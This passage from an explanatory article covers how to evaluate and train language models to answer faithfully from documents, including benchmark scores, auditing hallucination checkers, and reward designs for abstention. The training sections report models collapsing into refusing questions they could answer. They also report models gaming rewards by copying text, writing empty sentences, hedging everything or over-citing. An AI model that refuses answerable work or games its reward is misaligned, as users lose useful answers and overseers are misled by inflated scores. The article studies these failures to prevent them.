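| Model | Documents: useful and fully supported | Images: covers the essential facts | Images: no contradictions | Images: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
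| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 41.8% |

All of these models have successors. The document scores can't be compared with those from 2024, when the leader scored 83.6%, because the new judges are stricter. Both judges also come from companies whose models they rate. Jacovi and colleagues found that models scored their own answers about 3% higher on average, so small differences between companies mean little.

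The document test is a poor measure of how well a model makes inferences. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that required logical or mathematical reasoning or expert knowledge. In some of their instructions, they also told judges not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". Under that rule, a judge might well fail the sentence about Nicklaus's Masters wins.

FACTS Multimodal has a stronger safeguard against empty answers. For each question, people list the facts a good answer must include, and a judge model checks whether the answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. In one example, a model asked for a detailed description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong color and position for the artist's signature.

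Scoring coverage and contradictions separately shows a trade-off that the combined score hides. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and GPT-5 in 59.9%, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, in 64.7% of its answers compared with 57.3%. Their combined scores differ by two points, which is within the margin of error. Someone who will check the details might prefer Gemini 3 Pro's fuller answers, while GPT-5 would be safer for a product whose users cannot check.

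The contradiction check is more lenient than the test for documents. It fails only claims that conflict with the listed facts, common knowledge or the image, so a plausible invention that contradicts none of these can pass. It would probably allow the 24-hour book drop in an answer about the library notice. A test for answers from documents therefore needs a list of essential facts to catch empty answers and a check that the documents support the claims to catch inventions.

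### Auditing the checker

Before relying on a checker, a developer should test it on answers that people have labeled. The sample needs reasonable inferences as well as restatements and inventions, because otherwise a checker that rejects every inference could look very accurate. Pairs of answers are especially useful. One pair could give the same conclusion with and without its premise, and another could contrast "The library reopens on 21 March" with "The library could reopen as early as 21 March if the work finishes on time". A checker that gives both answers in a pair the same verdict is ignoring the premise or the wording.

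A purely random sample will contain too few of the hard cases. Only about 8% of VeriGray's sentences were Out-Dependent, so 500 random sentences from a similar source would include about 40. With 40 sentences, the measured error rate for that level could be off by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 7 points with 200. It is better to collect extra examples of the middle levels and report their error rates separately.

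The direction of the errors matters too. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five *decision models*, which return a verdict and a probability instead of text. On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's decision model had the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%, but made opposite mistakes. The last two columns apply their error rates to an illustrative batch of 1,000 answers, of which 150 contain something unsupported.

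| Judge | Unsupported answers missed | Good answers flagged | Caught out of 150 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 141 | 245 |
| Perplexity's model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 103 | 27 |

If people review every flagged answer, gpt-6-sol finds 38 more bad answers, but the reviewers have to read 386 answers instead of 130. The extra reading may be worthwhile for medical advice but wasteful for book recommendations. If software automatically deletes every answer gpt-6-sol flags, 245 good answers are lost. *SEVA* (2026), which describes another checker that too often labels claims unsupported, calls for a concrete procedure for passing cases to human reviewers. It also warns against using that checker to judge whether statements are true, since the checker only compares them with a particular source.

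A checker can send doubtful cases to people, but its stated confidence is an unreliable way to identify them. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, gpt-6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its mistakes. Sending people only the verdicts below 90% confidence would have missed most of these mistakes.

Confidence worked better for the decision models. When the strongest model passed the cases it was least confident about to a second model, balanced accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 84.6%, at a few percent of gpt-6-sol's cost. Simple majority voting among three models did worse than the strongest model alone. A person could review those cases instead of the second model, but that would cost more.

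Referral can also depend on the level of support. Ding and colleagues suggest letting a checker settle the sentences it labels Explicitly-Supported and referring the rest to experts. In their tests this lowered the error rate, but it sent many more sentences to people, and more than 5% of the sentences the models accepted were still unfaithful. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the accepted sentences, because a checker will not refer the ones it is confidently wrong about.

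## Training a model to infer without inventing

Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train the model that writes the answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to the same question, a judge model or a simple program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

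A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R_i is the score, or *reward*, of answer i. Training makes the model more likely to write that answer if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative. The model learns whatever raises the score, so it can pick up bad habits if the score only roughly measures how good an answer is.

### Why a supported-or-not score teaches silence

Suppose a judge checks every claim in an answer, and the answer earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A model asked when the library reopens could earn 1 by writing only that the notice gives no date, which always passes. If it adds that the repairs should end about 20 March, and the judge rejects that sound inference 60% of the time, its expected reward falls to 0.4. A more accurate judge would reduce the loss, but adding the inference could never raise the reward, so even a judge that rejected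 it 1% of the time would teach the model to leave it out.

Rewarding the share of supported sentences has a similar effect. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B this way to write long answers from retrieved passages. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and a measure of how often the answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Copying raised the reward because the checker rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones.

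The usual remedies caused new problems. A KL penalty, which penalizes a model for drifting from its original behavior, kept copying at the original level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. With a penalty on copying, the model refused 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its sentences were empty, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for image captions, where a single overall score reduced hallucinations but also made the captions shorter and less complete.

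A graded score can give the model a reason to include an inference. Suppose a reasonable, flagged inference adds 0.3 to the reward and a fabrication subtracts 1. If the judge mistakes the inference for a fabrication with probability m, including it pays on average when:

0.3(1 − m) − m > 0

A reasonable inference raises the expected score when m, the rate at which the judge wrongly rejects it, is below 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. A fabrication raises the expected score only if the judge mistakes it for a reasonable inference more than 77% of the time. These scores are illustrative, and changing them involves a trade-off. A bonus of 0.6 would keep reasonable inferences worthwhile even if the judge wrongly rejected up to 37.5% of them, but it would also make fabrications worthwhile if they fooled the judge more than 62.5% of the time.

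Current judges may not be accurate enough even for this. In Tamber and colleagues' test, the judge labeled 27% of harmless additions as unwanted. At that error rate, a model trained with a bonus of 0.3 would still learn to leave out reasonable inferences.

### Learning when the documents are enough

Early methods taught models to decline with examples to imitate. In R-Tuning (2024), developers find the questions a model gets wrong, change those answers to "I don't know", and train the model on the result. *FaithRL* (2026) compares such methods using Llama 3.1 8B and questions that require facts from several passages. Imitation made the model more cautious without helping it find more answers. R-Tuning cut hallucinated answers from 30.4% to 12.0% but left correct ones at 62.3%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised correct answers to 80.7%, with hallucinations at 16.1%.

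Zhang and colleagues, who built PFaithBench, used reinforcement learning to teach both skills. Their reward depends on whether the documents contain the answer:

| Response | Sufficient documents | Insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

If s is the chance that the documents are sufficient, and p is the chance of a right answer when they are, answering earns sp − (1 − s) on average and declining earns 1 − 2s. The model should therefore answer when:

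s > 2 / (3 + p)

When p is 0.8, the threshold is about 53%. Even if the model had no chance of being right, the threshold would be only 67%, because a wrong answer scores better than "I don't know" when the documents are sufficient. This reward teaches a model to recognize missing evidence but does little to discourage mistakes when the evidence is there.

The model also needs examples that force it to read the documents. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, all the training examples with sufficient documents were questions that required several facts, and all those with insufficient documents were questions about a single passage. Llama-3.1-8B appears to have learned to recognize the type of question instead of checking for evidence. It answered 63.4% of the several-fact questions when the evidence was missing, and declined 61.7% of the single-passage questions when the evidence was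 there. When the question types were swapped, the errors reversed, and the model wrongly declined 95.6% of the several-fact questions and wrongly answered 83.2% of the single-passage ones.

They then trained the model on each question both with and without the evidence. Strict accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right, rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on several-fact questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-passage questions. It also rose from 19.1% to 42.4% on counterfactual documents, which were not in the training data. The shortcut was much weaker in Qwen3-4B. That model improved on several-fact questions even with mismatched examples, but paired examples helped it more.

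The proportion of each kind of example also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on several-fact questions was 59.1% when half the training examples had sufficient documents and half had insufficient ones. It was zero when every example had insufficient documents, and 0.4% when every example had sufficient documents, because the model then over-answered 99.6% of the time. An even mix was also about the best for the other two models, and a reward that treated wrong answers and "I don't know" alike gave similar results. The benchmark itself is evenly split, so a model for a help page where most questions have answers might need a different mix.

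Zhang and colleagues report that this training did not harm the models' general abilities. Their results mostly support this, although Qwen3-4B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 34.9 to 31.0 after paired training. A bigger limitation for document questions is that neither the reward nor the benchmark allows for a partial answer or a guess labelled as one.

### Four other ways to reward declining

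Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allow for such guesses in *GRACE: Reinforcement Learning for Grounded Response and Abstention under Contextual Evidence*, which is unrelated to the GRACE benchmark. Their model must first choose between two forms of response. In one, it quotes the supporting sentences and then answers. In the other, it states that the documents are insufficient and can add a best guess with a warning. The reward comes in stages:

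- The model earns 0.5 for using either form correctly.
- It earns another 1 for choosing the form that matches the documents.
- If the documents are sufficient, it earns more according to how closely its quotation and answer match the expected ones.

To create training examples with insufficient documents, Zhao and colleagues replaced the key passage in a set of search results with a distracting one. These examples are harder than ones made with random passages, because the remaining text can still be about the right subject.

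In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe another method, AWA-RL. They trained models that search Wikipedia over several steps, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and something in between for declining. When they trained a model from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining, it refused 99.9% of questions. In principle, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. A model trained the same way but with no reward for declining got 49.3% of answers right. The model that refused probably learned to do so before it had learned to search well.

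AWA-RL avoids this by setting a separate reward for each question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first measure how often a model trained without abstention gets the question right, and call this p. The basic reward for declining is:

r = 1 − p^γ

Here γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.4, declining earns 0.6 when γ is 1, but only about 0.17 when γ is 0.2. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model declines more often than expected and raises it if the model declines less often. The best overall results came with γ at 0.2, after the model had learned to search by imitating a stronger model.

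Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used a single reward for declining but tried several values for it. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. On multiple-choice medical questions without documents, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B declined 7% of the time when the reward for declining was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, and 100% when it was 0.3. Qwen3-4B declined only 41% of the time at 0.3. The percentages are rough because the test had only about 100 questions, but the same reward clearly affected the two models very differently.

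*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that recognize that information is missing but answer anyway. Its method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. Training rewards the model for acting on that decision, and for answering correctly or declining when it should. After training, it declined in more than 99% of the cases where it had recognized that information was missing.

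The table compares results before and after training. For AWA-RL, the "before" results come from the same training without a reward for declining. Because the tests differ, the rows show what each method gained and lost, but they don't show which method is best.

| Method and model | Correct answers | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| PFaithBench pairs, Llama-3.1-8B, several-fact questions | 73.8% → 76.4% | Declined when it should: 43.4% → 81.9% |
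| Zhao and colleagues' GRACE, Qwen3-4B, research papers | 78.8% → 74.3% | Said the documents were insufficient when they were: 42.2% → 74.9% |
| AWA-RL, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% → 52.9% | Share of its answers that were right: 55.9% → 66.2% |
| Reward of 0.3 for declining, Qwen3-4B | 65.4% → 48.0% | Wrong answers: 27.3% → 10.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 91.8% → 86.8% | Declined when it should: 18.6% → 88.5% |

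In most rows, the model became more careful and gave fewer correct answers. The drop in correct answers can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier method, TrustAlign, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. One version declined 97.6% of the unanswerable questions about research papers but got only 9.7% of the answerable ones right. Results also depend on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B was overcautious on Wikipedia questions before GRACE training, which raised its correct answers from 27.4% to 88.9%. But the share of insufficient documents that it recognized fell from 89.2% to 44.6%.

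Some of these gains may not require training. When Gu and colleagues told the DeepSeek model to check for missing information first, it declined 52.7% of the questions it should have, up from 18.6%, and still got 89.1% of the answerable ones right. A developer should try an instruction like that before paying for training.

AWA-RL also has a drawback for answering from documents, because its reward depends on how often a model gets a question right, not on whether the documents contain the evidence. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that models often know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so people who ask about them could get more refusals.

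### When training collapses into refusal

A penalty for mistakes can teach a model to decline questions it answers well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under the earlier rule, a model with this reward should answer when its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). But reinforcement learning adjusts a model in many small steps, and the model may never learn to follow that rule.

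If a model tries to answer with probability a, training adjusts its willingness to answer in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. A model that nearly always declines therefore gets almost no evidence that answering would increase its reward. The same factor weakens the KL penalty, which is supposed to pull the model back toward its original behavior.

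The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer easy and hard questions using some of the same internal machinery.
- Declining is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

Hard questions then make the model less willing to answer even easy ones. The average reward rises toward zero as the model stops making mistakes, so a developer who watches only that number will think training is working.

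Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions without documents. On 500 questions the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the effect of the rewards for hard questions in a comparison run, the probability stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

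Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition. With a reward of 0.3 for declining, a model must be right more than 65% of the time to score higher by answering everything than by declining. Granite started at 46.8% and collapsed completely, while Qwen3-4B started at 67.5% and didn't. When declining carried a penalty of 0.25, the threshold fell to 37.5%, and Granite kept answering. This comparison was made after the fact, but it suggests that developers could quickly check a model's accuracy against the threshold before training.

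GRPO can also change the penalty. Suppose a group contains one answer and seven refusals. The answer's A_i is about 2.65 if it is right and earns 1, and about −2.65 if it is wrong and loses 4.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, although a penalty of 4.5 should set the threshold at 82%.

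The solution Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and report how confident it is. The developer then sets a threshold, and the finished product withholds answers below it. The method builds on Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who combined a reward for being right with a *Brier score* for stated confidence:

reward = wy + 1 − (y − c)²

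Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence, and w is the weight on being right. If w were zero, a model that was right 30% of the time and reported 30% confidence would score 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues show that w should be greater than 1, and they used 2. In their tests, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

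This solution may not carry over directly to document questions. In *FaithRL*'s comparison, Damani and colleagues' method got only 56.8% of answers right and hallucinated 39.1%, worse than an untrained model with a good prompt. Che and colleagues also read the model's confidence from its internal activity, not from its words. But they note that retrieved documents may prevent the collapse, because a model that usually has the evidence can answer most questions correctly.

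### Scoring more than two levels

None of the methods above scores claims by how well the documents support them. GRACE training comes closest to rewarding the model for flagging a guess, because the model earns 1.5 for saying that the documents are insufficient. But the guess itself doesn't affect the reward. "The notice doesn't say, but Mill Street has a 24-hour book drop" would earn as much as a careful estimate of when the repairs will end. The model also makes one choice for the whole response, so it cannot state one claim plainly and flag another.

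Pham, Vu and colleagues do use a graded score, in a method called Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns nothing if the model copied it, if it says no more than the question, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise its credit depends on p, the checker's confidence that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln κ

κ is the lowest confidence that counts as support. If κ is 0.5, a sentence with p at 0.75 earns about 0.58, and one with p at 1 earns the full 1. The method also compares sentences with one another instead of comparing whole answers, so a good sentence gains even if the answer around it is poor. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, it typically cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. But it grades the checker's certainty and not the kind of support, so a sentence that needs an outside fact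 could earn nothing even with a clear flag.

A fuller design could combine these parts. The following scores, which are illustrative, apply one to the library question:

| What the answer contains | Score |
|---|---|
| The facts from the notice that the reader needs | +1, once |
| A useful, reasonable inference or outside fact, with a suitable flag | +0.3 each, up to three |
| A reasonable inference stated as settled fact | −0.5 |
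| A needless hedge on something the notice makes clear | −0.2 |
| A copied or empty extra sentence | 0 |
| A fabrication, with or without a flag | −1 |

The well-flagged answer about the library book would earn 1.6 for the facts in the notice, the estimate of when the repairs will end and the remark about delays. The over-flagged answer would get 0.7, because it includes the same estimate but needlessly hedges three clear facts. A bare "I don't know" would get 0. The unflagged answer would get −0.5, because it states the reopening date as settled and invents a promise about fines.

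The judge would also need to see the user's request, which may rule out outside facts. It would have to make few enough errors that sound inferences are rewarded on average, so developers should measure its error rate before choosing the scores.

PFaithBench's pairs teach a model to notice whether the answer is in the document, but teaching it about likely conclusions would require more than two versions of each document. For example, the same question could be paired with a notice that states the reopening date, one that gives only the length of the repairs, and one that mentions neither. The best answer would be a plain statement for the first, an estimate labeled as such for the second, and an admission that the notice doesn't give the date for the third.

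A program could score the strength of a flag by turning its wording into a number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists hedging phrases with the range of confidence each one suggests. Language models produced those ranges, so developers should compare them with how real readers understand the phrases.

It is harder to check whether a claim came from the documents. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested a detector based on whether the model could have stated the same fact without the passage. Given one claim from memory and one from the passage, it would tell them apart about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It often fails because a model can know a fact and still take it from the passage. When the passage was altered, 191 of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made from memory followed the altered version. The reward should therefore depend on whether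 the documents support a claim, which also matters more to the reader than where the model got it.

Rewarding each reasoning step may also help. In an experiment with the GRACE benchmark, Pham, Le and Luu trained a small Qwen3 model to give correct answers, and the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. When they added a reward for faithful steps, both faithfulness and the answers improved. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that applying faithfulness rewards from the start slightly reduced performance, so its training began with correctness rewards alone and phased in the faithfulness rewards.

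These parts come from different tasks and mostly from small models, so they may not work well together. A developer could start with the graded score and paired documents, which address the most direct problems, and add the rest only if tests show a benefit.

### How a model can exploit a graded score

Rewarding flagged inferences may teach a model to hedge everything. If the judge accepts "Mill Street may have a book drop" as a flagged inference, the word "may" changes the score from -1 to 0.3. The judge therefore has to decide whether there is a reason for the claim before it looks at the flag.

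*ClaimDiff-RL* limits hedging in image captions by allowing some hedges for free and reducing the reward for each one above the limit:

R′ = R · exp(−k · max(0, n − n_free))

R is the original reward, n is the number of hedging phrases, n_free is the number allowed without penalty, and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k at 0.1, five hedges over the allowance would cut the reward by about 39%. The penalty discourages a model from hedging every sentence, but it doesn't distinguish useful hedges from useless ones. An answer about a vague contract may need more hedges than an answer about a clear one.

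A Brier score deals with this better because it rewards a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer has an average confidence score of 0.76. If it separates its answers into one half that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 30% of the time, and reports those figures as its confidence, it averages 0.85.

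A model that gets a bonus for every supported inference could also earn easy points with trivial claims, such as adding that the library will be closed on 10 March, 11 March and 12 March. Pham, Vu and colleagues' test for empty sentences might not catch these claims, because they contain more information than the question. Limiting the number of bonuses would help, as would giving credit only for claims that affect what the reader should do. Pham, Vu and colleagues' rule against copying could also go too far for documents such as contracts, where a user often needs the exact wording.

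A model can learn to raise its score from the judge without improving its answers. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) warns that a medical model can cite many observations for each claim so that at least one is likely to support it, and therefore limits how much the model retrieves. Citations chosen this way would raise the score but make the answer harder for a doctor to check.

A rising reward is weak evidence of progress for the same reason. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats its rising reward curve only as a sign that the model was fitting the judge, and reports a separate comparison by an independent judge. In Pham, Vu and colleagues' tests, every standard method raised the reward, but two judge models that compared whole answers rated none of the resulting answers above the untrained model's. Authored-Sentence Credit only matched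 the untrained model in that comparison, even though its sentences were more reliable.

Developers should test the trained model with a judge that comes from a different model family and had no part in training, and have people read a sample of the answers. The sample should include answers to questions where the best response is an inference flagged as such. If the model fabricates less but also stops making these inferences, it has mostly learned to say less.
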